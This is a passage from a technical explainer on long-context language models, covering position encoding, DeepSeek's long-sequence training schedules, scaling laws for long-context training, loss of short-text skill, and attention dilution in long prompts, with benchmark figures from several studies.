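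This isn't a limit on the whole model, because different heads can specialize. In 49 task settings, Wu and colleagues found that reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversed preferences and retrieval tasks from blurred positions. Changing the strength of the fast pairs, without any training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the largest gains across tasks, so typical gains are presumably smaller. According to *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026), some developers leave rotary positions out of selected layers altogether so that heads there can match content regardless of distance.

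### Why long distances are rare in training

Even a long training sequence gives the model little practice at relating tokens that are far apart. A sequence of $L$ tokens contains $L-m$ pairs of tokens at distance $m$, so almost $L$ pairs are neighbors and only one pair spans the whole sequence. Distances greater than two-thirds of the sequence length account for only a ninth of all pairs.

Short documents make the imbalance worse. Developers pack several documents into one training sequence, and DeepSeek lets each token attend only to its own document. In a million-token sequence made of ten 100,000-token documents, no token can therefore attend to another more than 100,000 tokens away.

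*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) compares models trained on up to a trillion tokens, in sequences of about 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. The model trained on longer sequences reached the same effective length after fewer training tokens. But both could use information 1,280 tokens away once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in training, which suggests that how often a distance occurs matters more than the nominal window. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that most open models had an effective context well below half their training length.

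A slow rotary pair may also get little practice at some of the angles it reaches in training, because few texts contain anything worth looking up at those distances. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a method called LongRoPE2 that allows for this. To find which pairs need slowing, it tries different settings and measures how well the model predicts information planted far back in a text, rather than relying on rotation speeds alone.

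### DeepSeek's training schedules

DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. Flash used dense attention for its first trillion training tokens. At the 64,000-token stage, DeepSeek briefly warmed up the indexer, then used sparse attention for the rest of training. Pro followed the same plan with a longer dense stage.

The order makes sense because an untrained indexer would choose entries nearly at random. The main network would then have to learn from the wrong entries, and the indexer would have no good attention patterns to learn from.

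V4.1-Flash, however, did without the dense stage:

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Sequence lengths | 4K, 16K, 64K, 1M | 4K, 16K, 64K, 1M | 64K, 1M |
| Sparse attention | from 64K, after a dense stage | from 64K, after a longer dense stage | from the start |

DeepSeek trained the newer model with sparse attention at 64,000 tokens from the first step, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no instability, so starting with dense attention is not essential. It is unclear whether leaving it out affects quality, because the two generations also differ in data and design. Starting at 64,000 tokens may have a disadvantage, because *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) finds that training windows beyond an intermediate length reduce what a model can answer from memory. DeepSeek switched to million-token sequences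 after 34 trillion training tokens and used them for the last 11 trillion, about a quarter of the total.

### What long sequences take

With standard attention, such a schedule would take far more computation than training only on short sequences. In a model with Llama 2 70B's design, each token in a million-token training sequence takes about ten times as much computation as one in a 4,096-token sequence. Training that model on V4.1-Flash's schedule would take enough computation to train it on 3.7 times as many tokens in 4,096-token sequences. V4.1-Flash avoids most of this extra computation because it uses sparse attention, which makes its computation per token grow little with sequence length.

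Saving memory is harder when training a model than when using it. Calculating how to adjust the weights requires intermediate results from every layer for the whole sequence, and these take up far more memory than the compressed cache. In V4-Pro, storing a single 16-bit vector per token and layer would take 917 GB for a million tokens, the memory of 11 or 12 H100s. Developers can save memory by discarding many of these results and recomputing them when needed, but this adds computation.

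They also divide each sequence among machines. DeepSeek gives each machine a continuous stretch of text, but a group of tokens that the model pools together may cross the boundary between two machines. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each machine first sends its last few unpooled entries to the next one, which completes the group. All the machines then exchange their pooled entries so every token can attend to everything before it in its document.

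Each training step also fits fewer sequences when they are longer. V4.1-Flash processes 100.6 million tokens per step, which is enough for about 24,500 sequences of 4,096 tokens but only 96 sequences of a million tokens.

Finally, suitable long documents are scarce. DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and technical reports when collecting long documents for V4. For V4.1-Flash, it split extremely long documents in advance to spread them evenly over the training steps. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu et al., 2026) gives the full breakdown of a data mixture for training on 32,000-token sequences. About 65% of the sampled text came from documents shorter than 32,000 tokens, and only 2.7% came from documents of at least 512,000 tokens.

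### How much long training is enough

Many developers train on long sequences only briefly, at the end of training. To test whether more long-sequence training would help, Qiao and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 31 million to 821 million parameters, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors. Each model trained first on 4,000-token sequences and then on 32,000-token sequences. For each of the four smaller sizes, the team combined five amounts of training at the shorter length with five amounts at the longer length. They tested nine combinations for the largest size, for a total of 109 across all sizes.

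To measure long-range skill, the researchers looked only at tokens that depend on distant text. They used a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, to pick out the tokens in government reports that it predicted well with the full context but much worse with only about 4,000 tokens. These made up 1.4% of all tokens. The perplexity $P$ on these tokens followed the law

$$\ln P=C+a_1N^{-\alpha}+a_2D_{\text{short}}^{-\beta}+a_3D_{\text{long}}^{-\gamma}$$

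where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D_{\text{short}}$ and $D_{\text{long}}$ are the numbers of training tokens in the two stages, and the other letters are fitted constants. When the team fitted the law to the four smaller sizes, it predicted the results for the largest with an average error of 1.7%.

Filling in the fitted constants shows how much each ingredient matters for the largest model. Lower values are better.

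| Ingredient | Exponent | Term in the law | Reduction if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 821 million parameters | 0.208 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 370 billion short-stage tokens | 0.221 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 41 billion long-stage tokens | 0.235 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Doubling the model's size helps most, but it also doubles the number of parameters used to process every token in both stages. Doubling the long stage adds only 10% to the number of training tokens. Each long-stage token takes a little more than twice the computation of a short-stage token, but under the law, additional long training is about four times as effective per token at this point, so it improves the use of distant text more for the same computation.

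The law has separate terms for model size and long-stage training, so the benefit of long-stage training doesn't depend on the size of the model. More of it can also partly make up for a smaller model. By the same fit, going from 41 billion to 99 billion long-stage tokens helps about as much as making the model a quarter larger.

The team did that longer run with the 821-million-parameter model and found no clear stopping point. Accuracy on one retrieval task with several questions rose from 19% at the first measurement, after about 4 billion tokens, to 45% at the end, after 99 billion. Most of the gains came from retrieval tasks of medium difficulty, while accuracy on the hardest tasks, including following chains of variables, stayed close to zero. The benefits remained after the context was extended further, to 128,000 tokens, and after later fine-tuning.

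The law predicts diminishing returns but doesn't identify a point at which to stop training. However, a developer can fit a curve to the first part of a long stage and estimate how much the rest would help. For the 821-million-parameter model, the first 16 billion tokens were enough for a reasonable forecast.

The formula can't hold at DeepSeek's scale. Its constant $C$ is negative (−0.82 in this fit), so with enough parameters and data it predicts a perplexity below 1, which is impossible. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the prediction reaches 1 at 11 trillion tokens in each stage, and V4.1-Flash used 11 trillion tokens for its million-token stage alone. The experiments also provide no evidence about sequences of a million tokens.

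### Losing skill on short texts

A model that learns to read longer texts can get worse at short ones. *LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended Llama-3-8B's context from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and 128,000 by raising the rotary base and training on a billion tokens. The paper compared the model's average score on 17 short-text benchmarks with its score on the long-context test RULER.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Short-text average | RULER |
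|---|---|---|
| Original, 8,000 tokens | 55.2 | – |
| 32,000, long texts only | 51.0 | 82.8 |
| 32,000, mixed lengths | 45.9 | 85.0 |
| 32,000, distillation | 54.6 | 84.1 |
| 128,000, long texts only | 50.1 | 69.7 |
| 128,000, mixed lengths | 43.3 | 69.6 |
| 128,000, distillation | 53.9 | 68.4 |

Training only on long texts lowered the short-text average by four or five points. The coding score fell the most, from 41 to about 30. Extending Mistral-7B's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered its score by more than ten points.

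The researchers identify two causes of the drop in short-text performance. First, changing the rotary speeds alters the vectors inside the model even for short inputs, and later training only partly restores them. Second, the model forgets some of what it had learned as that training continues. In one experiment, short-text scores recovered within about 32 training steps, or roughly 70 million tokens, and then gradually declined. More training helps repair the vectors but also increases forgetting.

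The usual compromise is to mix short texts back into the training data. In one test, replacing half the long texts with texts of 8,000 tokens improved scores on all four benchmarks. But the mixed-length models in the table did worse than those trained only on long texts, mainly because reading comprehension scores dropped from about 61 to 35. This may be because most of their short texts were only 1,000 tokens long.

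Distillation worked better. The original and extended models read the same short text, and training pushes the extended model's internal vectors toward the original's in a few selected layers. In another part of the training, the extended model reads a short text whose position numbers have large gaps, as if the text were spread over a long document, and learns to produce the same output as the original model does with normal numbering. At 32,000 tokens, this preserved 99% of the average score on short-text tasks without lowering the RULER score. At 128,000 tokens, the RULER score was slightly lower than after training on long texts alone.

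Simpler methods also help. Averaging the weights of the original and extended models raised the coding score from 29 to 35 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 40 for distillation. LongRoPE2 uses the original rotary speeds for short training texts and the slower ones for long texts, so that the two kinds of training interfere less.

These losses come from light training on a finished model. Dong and colleagues note that earlier developers who used more than 100 billion tokens largely avoided the losses, and their models sometimes improved on short texts. This fits the advice not to stop long-context training early, but large developers also have better and more varied data, so the amount of training isn't the only difference.

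### Reinforcement learning on long agent runs

Predicting the next token in books and papers doesn't teach a model to work through a task that takes hundreds of steps, so DeepSeek adds reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. For coding agents, automated tests determine whether an attempt succeeds.

The maximum length of an attempt limits what the model can learn. If the limit is 200,000 tokens, the model never completes a task that needs 500,000 and gets no reward for it. When DeepSeek raised the limit to a million tokens for V4.1-Flash, scores kept improving on very long tasks, such as those in the coding test Terminal-Bench 3.0. Part of the improvement may come from the extra training that accompanied the longer limit.

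Attempts vary widely in length, so if every training step has to wait for the slowest one, most of the chips sit idle. DeepSeek instead starts new attempts as others finish and trains as soon as enough results are available. But short attempts finish first and dominate the early batches, which can teach the model to be brief. DeepSeek counters this by discarding some of the early short results and limiting how many attempts from each dataset run at once.

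Interruptions can create the same bias. Suppose the system interrupts an attempt once every 100,000 tokens on average and restarts it from scratch. An attempt of 10,000 tokens then has a 90% chance of finishing without interruption, and one of 500,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. Long attempts would almost disappear from the training data. DeepSeek saves each token as the model writes it, along with the KV cache, so an interrupted attempt can continue where it stopped.

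Different versions of the model may also write different parts of a long attempt, because the weights change at each training step. DeepSeek keeps the old cache to avoid reading the whole history again, so the new weights work with keys and values computed by the old ones. To limit the damage, it restricts the share of outdated material in training and ignores tokens from versions that are too old.

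## Long training windows and the knowledge stored in the weights

Dong and colleagues studied finished models that lost skill when their developers extended the context window. Using a long window earlier, during pretraining, may also change how much a model stores in its weights. The argument for this starts from the idea that training compresses text.

### Prediction as compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability of $p$, an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for it. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The training loss is the average of these code lengths, up to a constant factor, so lowering the loss means finding a shorter encoding of the training text.

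A model can shorten the encoding of a text by using information from its weights or its context. Suppose a book on astronomy mentions on page 10 that Neptune's largest moon is Triton, and the name comes up again on page 200. A model whose window reaches back to page 10 can copy the name, while one with a shorter window has to get it from its weights.

Training changes the weights most where predictions are poor. The push toward the correct token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. It is therefore 50 times weaker when the model gives "Triton" a probability of 99% than when it gives 50%. If the model can reach 99% just by copying the word from earlier in the context, training does little to store the fact in the weights.

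*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, an August 2026 paper from Johns Hopkins University, calls this the Information Abundance Paradox. It predicts that a model trained with plenty of relevant context will do well when such context is available, but worse than other models when the context is missing or misleading.

### What a longer context makes possible

The paper supports the idea with a short proof. Let $\tau$ stand for whatever distinguishes the actual source of the training text from other possible sources, and $W$ for the trained weights. The information that the weights hold about the source is the mutual information $I(W;\tau)$, the quantity that *L²M* estimated between two parts of a text. Now set a limit $\rho$ on the average error. Let $\mathcal I_k(\rho)$ be the least information the weights can hold if a model that reads $k$ tokens of context is to stay within that limit. The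 proposition is that for any longer context $m$,

$$\mathcal I_m(\rho)\le\mathcal I_k(\rho)$$

To prove it, take any model that stays within the limit with $k$ tokens. Give it $m$ tokens and let it ignore all but the original $k$. Its weights and predictions are the same, so its error is too. Every solution for the short context is therefore also a solution for the long one, and adding solutions can't raise the minimum.

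Suppose the source writes in one of 1,024 equally likely ciphers, and the model must decode its messages without error. With no examples in the context, the weights need 10 bits to identify the cipher. If the context always contains enough decoded examples to identify it, the weights need none of those bits, though a model may still store them.

The proposition therefore shows what is possible, but training may produce a different result. The model in the proof ignores the extra text and stores exactly as much as before. Training lowers the loss rather than minimizing stored information, and keeping a fact in the weights does no harm as long as there is room for it.

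### Pretraining on long books

To study the effects of training, the researchers pretrained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old works. They kept only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window held more of the same book. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens (four passes through 2.5 billion) in 9,537 steps. Models of the same size differed only in their training window, which had one of seven lengths from 512 to 32,768 tokens.

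Lengthening the training window improved results up to a point, then made them worse. Scores peaked at about 2,048 tokens on both SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and closed-book multiple-choice questions, which come without supporting text. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. All four model sizes showed this pattern. Training the largest model with the longest window took 118 GPU-hours, compared with 36 at 2,048 tokens, and gave worse results on these tests.

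To check whether length itself was the cause, the team built windows by stitching together 512-token pieces of different books. These windows had nothing useful far back, and the loss stayed nearly flat, within 0.07 of its value at 512 tokens. Both the early gain and the later decline therefore seem to depend on related text at a distance. The team ran this check only on the two smallest models and measured only how well they predicted text.

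The results fit the paradox, but the length of the test inputs could also explain them more simply. All the tests, including the text-prediction tests (Penn Treebank, LAMBADA and WikiSPAN), used short inputs, and the best training window tended to grow with input length.

| Test | Average input, tokens | Best training window, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 28 | 512 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 |
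| LAMBADA | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN | 504 | 8,192 |

A model trained on long windows gets little practice at predicting from a few words. Only 0.2% of the tokens in a 32,768-token window have fewer than 65 tokens before them, compared with 13% in a 512-token window. The model may therefore know just as much and still be worse at answering a short question. The paper treats practice with short openings as equal in the coherent and stitched windows, but a stitched window contains a fresh start every 512 tokens, so the check can't rule out lack of practice as the explanation.

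### Fine-tuning with relevant documents

Another experiment in the paper keeps the length of the training input about the same and varies only its relevance. The team fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Eight one-sentence documents, written by a Gemini model, came before each question. Depending on the run, 0, 4 or 8 of them supported the correct answer, and the rest came from another subject.

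The researchers then asked new questions with no documents, with eight supporting documents, or with eight that pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent after training with 0 and with 8 relevant documents.

| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.6 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.6 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
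| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.7 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Training with relevant documents made every model better at using good documents and much easier to mislead. When tested without documents, the models lost about 2 to 6 points of accuracy, although the drop for the 8-billion-parameter model was not statistically significant. The largest model scored below the 63.5% it had reached before fine-tuning. Putting eight irrelevant sentences before each question, as in the runs with no relevant documents, didn't restore the lost accuracy, so the drop isn't just a reaction to an unfamiliar format.

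The test questions were new, so the models had to answer them mostly from what they had learned in pretraining. The drop suggests that they used this knowledge less, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was missing from the weights.

An earlier study found a similar change in preference without a loss on short tasks. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B that already had a 512,000-token window. They trained a separate model on each of five datasets, three of long texts and two of short ones, using a billion tokens per model. On nine short-text benchmarks, the models trained on long texts averaged 57.8 to 58.3, and those trained on short texts averaged 53.4 and 57.5. The two short-text models differ by 4.1 points, but the better one is within 0.8 points of all the long-text models, so the content of the datasets may matter more than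 the length of their texts.

But when the context contradicted the knowledge stored in their weights, the models trained on long texts relied too much on the context, and those trained on short texts relied too much on their weights. Zheng and colleagues reduced both biases by training on a mix of long and short texts.

### From feed-forward layers to attention

Earlier research links stored facts mainly to the feed-forward networks and the use of context to attention. The Johns Hopkins team therefore compared the size of these two parts' gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. During pretraining, the ratio of feed-forward to attention gradients fell by 0.04 to 0.05 each time the window doubled. In fine-tuning, the ratio was lower with eight relevant documents than with none in all 20 combinations of model and subject.

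Larger gradients don't necessarily mean more stored knowledge, so the team also tested the two parts separately. They fine-tuned the three smallest Qwen3 models with relevant documents, updating either only attention or only the feed-forward networks. The attention-only models were 2 to 9 points more accurate with supporting documents and 6 to 12 points less accurate with misleading ones. Without documents they were 2 to 3 points worse, a difference that was significant for only one of the three. So the evidence that attention updates increase reliance on the context is stronger than the evidence that they weaken stored knowledge.

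Training with relevant context doesn't always make a model depend on it. In another experiment, models with up to 7.5 million parameters learned simple rules with worked examples in the prompt. Adding examples made the models depend on them more in tasks that transformed strings of bits or letters, but not in digit arithmetic and only a little in a simple cipher. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* argues that dependence grows when learning to follow the examples is easier than learning the rule. In the bit and letter tasks, the average gradient shrank as the number of examples grew, which the paper takes as a sign of a simpler solution.

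### Released models with short and long windows

For larger models, the paper compares short-context and long-context versions of two families, at sizes from 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3 has versions with context lengths of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has checkpoints with 8,000 and 65,000. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the long-context version did significantly worse in 20 of 24 comparisons.

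The long versions had trained on more data, so the researchers argue that data quality alone can't explain the gap. But developers made the long versions by training the short ones further, and the altered position encoding and forgetting that Dong and colleagues describe could also have caused the gap.

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) shows that changing the position encoding can by itself lower a model's benchmark scores. Changing the rotary base of Llama-3-8B, without any training, lowered its MMLU score from 66.5 to 64.7 and its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 44.7 to 40.1. After fine-tuning on a mixture of long texts, the scores were 63.1 and 40.6. About half the loss on MMLU and all of the loss on GSM8K can therefore arise before any training on long texts.

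### A best window that grows with the data

Long windows may also hurt because they are harder to learn from. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, divide the loss of a model with a window of $l$ tokens into two parts:

$$H(P,Q_l)=H(P,P_l)+D_{KL}(P_l,Q_l)$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of the text, $P_l$ is the best possible predictor that sees only the last $l$ tokens, and $Q_l$ is the trained model. The first term on the right is the loss that even the best predictor would have. It falls with diminishing returns as the window grows, roughly following $C_0+C/l^{\gamma}$. The other term is the gap between the trained model and the best predictor. It grows with the window because the model has more complicated patterns to learn from the same amount of data.

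More training data narrows the gap between a model's actual loss and the best possible loss. Suppose doubling the window lowers the best possible loss by 0.02. If doubling also widens the gap by 0.03 when data is scarce, the model's loss rises by 0.01. If it widens the gap by only 0.01 when data is plentiful, the loss falls by 0.01.

Shi and colleagues tested this with a six-layer version of GPT-2, trained on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. They used only documents longer than the longest window. For each amount of data, performance declined beyond a best window length, which grew with the data. Each model predicted text with the same window it had trained on, so short test inputs can't explain the decline.

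A similar balance can arise when a trained model reads a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B was tested on questions about a collection of paragraphs, with the relevant one placed at random. It did best when it had access to only about the last 6,000 tokens, even though this sometimes left out the answer.

For large models, more training data should make longer windows worthwhile if long windows hurt because their patterns are hard to learn, but it may not help if they hurt because copying from the context replaces storing knowledge in the weights. The Project Gutenberg experiment varied the size of the model and Shi and colleagues' training experiment varied the data, but neither varied both. The Johns Hopkins team considers the two explanations complementary.

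### Starting short and lengthening the window

If long windows mainly hurt early in training, a developer could begin with short ones. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained models with up to a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using fixed windows of 512 to 16,384 tokens. Shorter windows generally gave better scores on nine standard benchmarks. This held for several ways of packing documents into a window and even for models without position encoding.

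The result also held when the documents in a window were unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the stitched-window check. Unrelated documents offer little to copy, so the paradox doesn't explain why a longer window would hurt. The effect may be too small for the check to detect. In Zhu and colleagues' 120-million-parameter models, training with short windows first changed the loss by about 0.05, while the stitched-window results varied by up to 0.07.

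The SkyLadder method lengthens the window at every stage of training until it reaches the target. At step $t$ the window is

$$w(t)=\min\big(w_e,\;w_s+\lfloor\alpha t\rfloor\big)$$

where $w_s$ and $w_e$ are the starting and final lengths. With the default settings, the window starts at 32 tokens, grows by one token every eight steps and reaches 8,192 after about 65,000 of 100,000 steps. The training text stays the same, but a mask prevents tokens from attending across the borders of the current window.

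With a final window of 8,192 tokens, this raised a billion-parameter model's average on the standard benchmarks from 46.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on open questions without documents, the closest test here of the knowledge stored in the weights, rose from 9.0% to 13.2%. The average on long-input tests fell slightly, from 15.3% to 14.3%, although it rose in most of the other experiments.

The next table compares schedules for billion-parameter models with a final window of 32,768 tokens, trained on cleaner web text. The scores are average accuracies in percent.

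| Training window | Standard tests | Long-input tests |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 throughout | 50.7 | 9.7 |
| Rising steadily from 32 to 32,768 | 54.3 | 13.5 |
| 4,096 for 97% of training, then 32,768 | 52.9 | 2.7 |

Of these schedules, a late jump to the long window is the closest to common practice, and the model trained this way did badly on long inputs. It may have had too little training to adapt, since the long stage had only 3 billion tokens. The steady schedule also cut training time by 22% compared with using the full window throughout.

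More practice with short inputs can't fully explain the gain. Zhu and colleagues also ran the schedule in reverse, shrinking the window over 64 billion tokens before a final stage of 36 billion at full length. The model got about the same amount of training at each length, but it averaged 52.6% on standard tests, compared with 55.2% for the short-to-long order and 52.5% for a fixed window. The order matters, perhaps because a model that starts with short windows learns to focus its attention better. The researchers found that such a model's attention was more concentrated and put less weight on the first token in the window, which often attracts attention regardless of its content.

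For the 120-million-parameter model, the schedule's benefit over a fixed window shrank as training grew longer. The schedule lowered the loss on short inputs by 0.096 with 12.5 billion training tokens, 0.068 with 50 billion and 0.048 with 100 billion. One would expect this if long windows are mainly harder to learn from. But at a fixed 100 billion tokens, the gain on standard tests rose from 1.1 points for the smallest model to 3.5 points for one with 3 billion parameters.

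Both trends make sense if the effect depends on the amount of training data per parameter. The smallest model had about 830 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 33. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash falls between them at about 80, so its training on 45 trillion tokens doesn't by itself rule out the effect.

### What this implies for large models

The evidence that long training windows cause a serious loss of knowledge in large models is still weak. The pretraining experiments stop at 750 million parameters in one study and 3 billion in another, and none uses a window longer than 32,768 tokens. The Project Gutenberg models learned only from books, which contain little of the modern science and medicine that some of the closed-book questions cover.

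Those models also had far more related text in their windows than a large model usually has. Most documents are short. In the web text that Zhu and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of contexts reached 8,192 tokens when each token could attend only to its own document. DeepSeek also limits attention to a token's own document, so a typical token in V4.1-Flash's 64,000-token sequences probably has much less text to copy from than the sequence length suggests. Although DeepSeek looks for long documents, starting training at this length is probably less harmful than the book experiments imply.

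A long window also can't help with the first mention of a fact in a document. If the astronomy book first names Triton on page 10, the model has to predict the name there without an earlier copy in the window, so the pressure to store it in the weights remains. A long window mostly removes the pressure at later mentions. Cutting a 65,536-token novel into 512-token windows creates 128 fresh starts, compared with two for 32,768-token windows, and after each one the model may have to predict the hero's name again without an earlier mention. Storing that name in the weights would be of little use outside the novel, so the model loses little by not storing facts like this.

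Many large models do most of their training on short sequences, so much of their general knowledge is already in the weights before any long stage begins. V4.1-Flash starts at 64,000 tokens, which makes the effect on its knowledge harder to judge. DeepSeek has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on shorter windows, which would show how much knowledge this schedule loses.

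There is better evidence for a stronger tendency to trust the context, which appeared in models of up to 14 billion parameters and in two independent fine-tuning studies. This tendency helps when a user supplies an accurate document newer than the model's training data, but hurts when the document contains an error the model could have corrected from its own knowledge.

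## Why reasoning gets worse as the input grows

Suppose page 3 of a lease sets the rent at $2,000 a month, and page 90 halves it for any month when the elevator is out of order. A maintenance log on page 200 lists a breakdown in March. Given only these three facts, a model can easily work out that the tenant owes $1,000 for March. Given the whole document, the same model may miss the clause on page 90, use a similar clause about the parking garage instead, or find all three facts and still answer $2,000 because its reasoning is less reliable when the input is long. None of these failures comes from missing knowledge, since the model's weights are the same in both cases.

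### How attention spreads out

A model can miss evidence because softmax divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. Suppose one token holds the evidence and the other $n-1$ tokens all have the same, lower score. If the evidence leads by $a$, its weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+n-1}$$

With a lead of 10, the evidence gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. It matches the query as well as before, but the small weights of the other tokens add up. Keeping half the weight among $n$ tokens requires a lead of $\ln(n-1)$, which is 6.9 at a thousand tokens and 13.8 at a million. Measurements by Chen, Feng and colleagues imply that nearly all the scores in a head fall within a range roughly 12 to 21 wide, so a lead of 13.8 would take up most or all of that range.

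Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this dilution at up to about a million tokens. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on collections of 256 short documents to name the one that answers a question. On one set of questions, it chose correctly 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000. In the layer where the model settles on its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%.

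Some of the lost information was still present in individual heads. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, but the model named it for only 19% because the other heads outweighed the ones that were right.

### Ways to sharpen attention

One remedy multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input. Scalable-Softmax, a method by Ken Nakanishi that *SharpDraft* (2026) describes, uses a multiple of $\ln n$, which doubles between a thousand tokens and a million. If the evidence leads by 8 at a thousand tokens, it gets 75% of the weight. At a million tokens, the same lead would give it only 0.3%. Scaling raises the lead to 16 and the weight to 90%.

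The logarithm is exactly right only when all the competitors score the same. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many competitors score close to the top. If the factor is too small, the head can't separate the best candidates, and if it is too large, the head reads a single token. In the paper's tests on texts longer than an older Qwen model's training window, the model predicted text best with a factor that grew as $(\ln n)^2$ or slightly faster. In a small GPT model that learned its own factor for each length, the factor grew at a rate closer to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that even within one model, different heads need different scaling.

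A model also has to train with the sharper softmax to benefit from it. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) sharpened the attention of an already trained Llama model by about 11%, and its answers got worse. *Learning to Focus* (2025) reports large gains on long inputs for models trained with sharper attention from the start.

An attention sink is a slot that absorbs attention weight when no token is relevant to a head. Ordinary models often use the first token this way, and some newer ones have a dedicated slot without a value. The sink keeps a head from passing on an average of irrelevant tokens. It can't restore the weight of diluted evidence, because it only adds another term to the softmax denominator.

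Sparse selection removes most entries before the softmax. If a layer reads 1,024 entries instead of a million, the score lead an entry needs to get half the weight falls from 13.8 to 6.9. However, selection keeps the entries that best match the query, so it removes unrelated text but leaves the most confusing passages. It also fails completely if it leaves out the evidence.

Gollapudi and colleagues compared these remedies on two sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model chose the right document from among 10,000. In the version with selection, a middle layer picks 256 documents for the later layers to read. The last row is a conventional search model of the same size, which scores each document separately and so has no softmax to dilute.

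| Method | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Learned sink | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic scaling | about 17 | 57 |
| Selection of 256 documents | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Scaling and selection | about 20 | about 73 |
| Conventional search model | 20.2 | 79.5 |

Scaling and selection recover most of the accuracy lost to dilution. But even the search model does badly on MS MARCO, although it got 95.5% right with 500 documents. Most of the remaining errors there probably come from documents that are hard to tell apart, a problem that sharper attention can't fix.

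### Lost in the middle

The position of evidence in the input can also affect accuracy. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models used information at the start and end of the input better than information in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position was U-shaped. This finding led to the common advice to put important material first or last.

The effect now depends on the model and the task. Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, placed a fact at 11 positions in long texts and found no notable difference in performance between them. *General Decision Models* (2026) still finds the U-shaped pattern in three models, with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The models had to answer questions about a short story whose sentences were scattered through a longer text.

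### Chroma's tests of 18 models

The position test was part of Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code, and later studies support several of its findings.

In most of the tests, the researchers hid one sentence in a long text and asked the model about it, changing only the surrounding text. In one test, they wrote eight versions of the hidden sentence that resembled the question to different degrees. Many models found even the least similar versions in short inputs, but as the input grew, accuracy fell faster for these than for the close matches. This fits the dilution explanation, because a weaker match starts with a smaller advantage over the surrounding text.

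Another test added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice to write every day. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers.

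All 18 models did better, on average, when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text at random than when it left the essays intact. This is unexpected, because a stray sentence would seem to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma has no explanation for it.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered them once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with only the relevant parts, and thinking modes narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The full histories also contained passages that looked relevant, so this test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of distraction.

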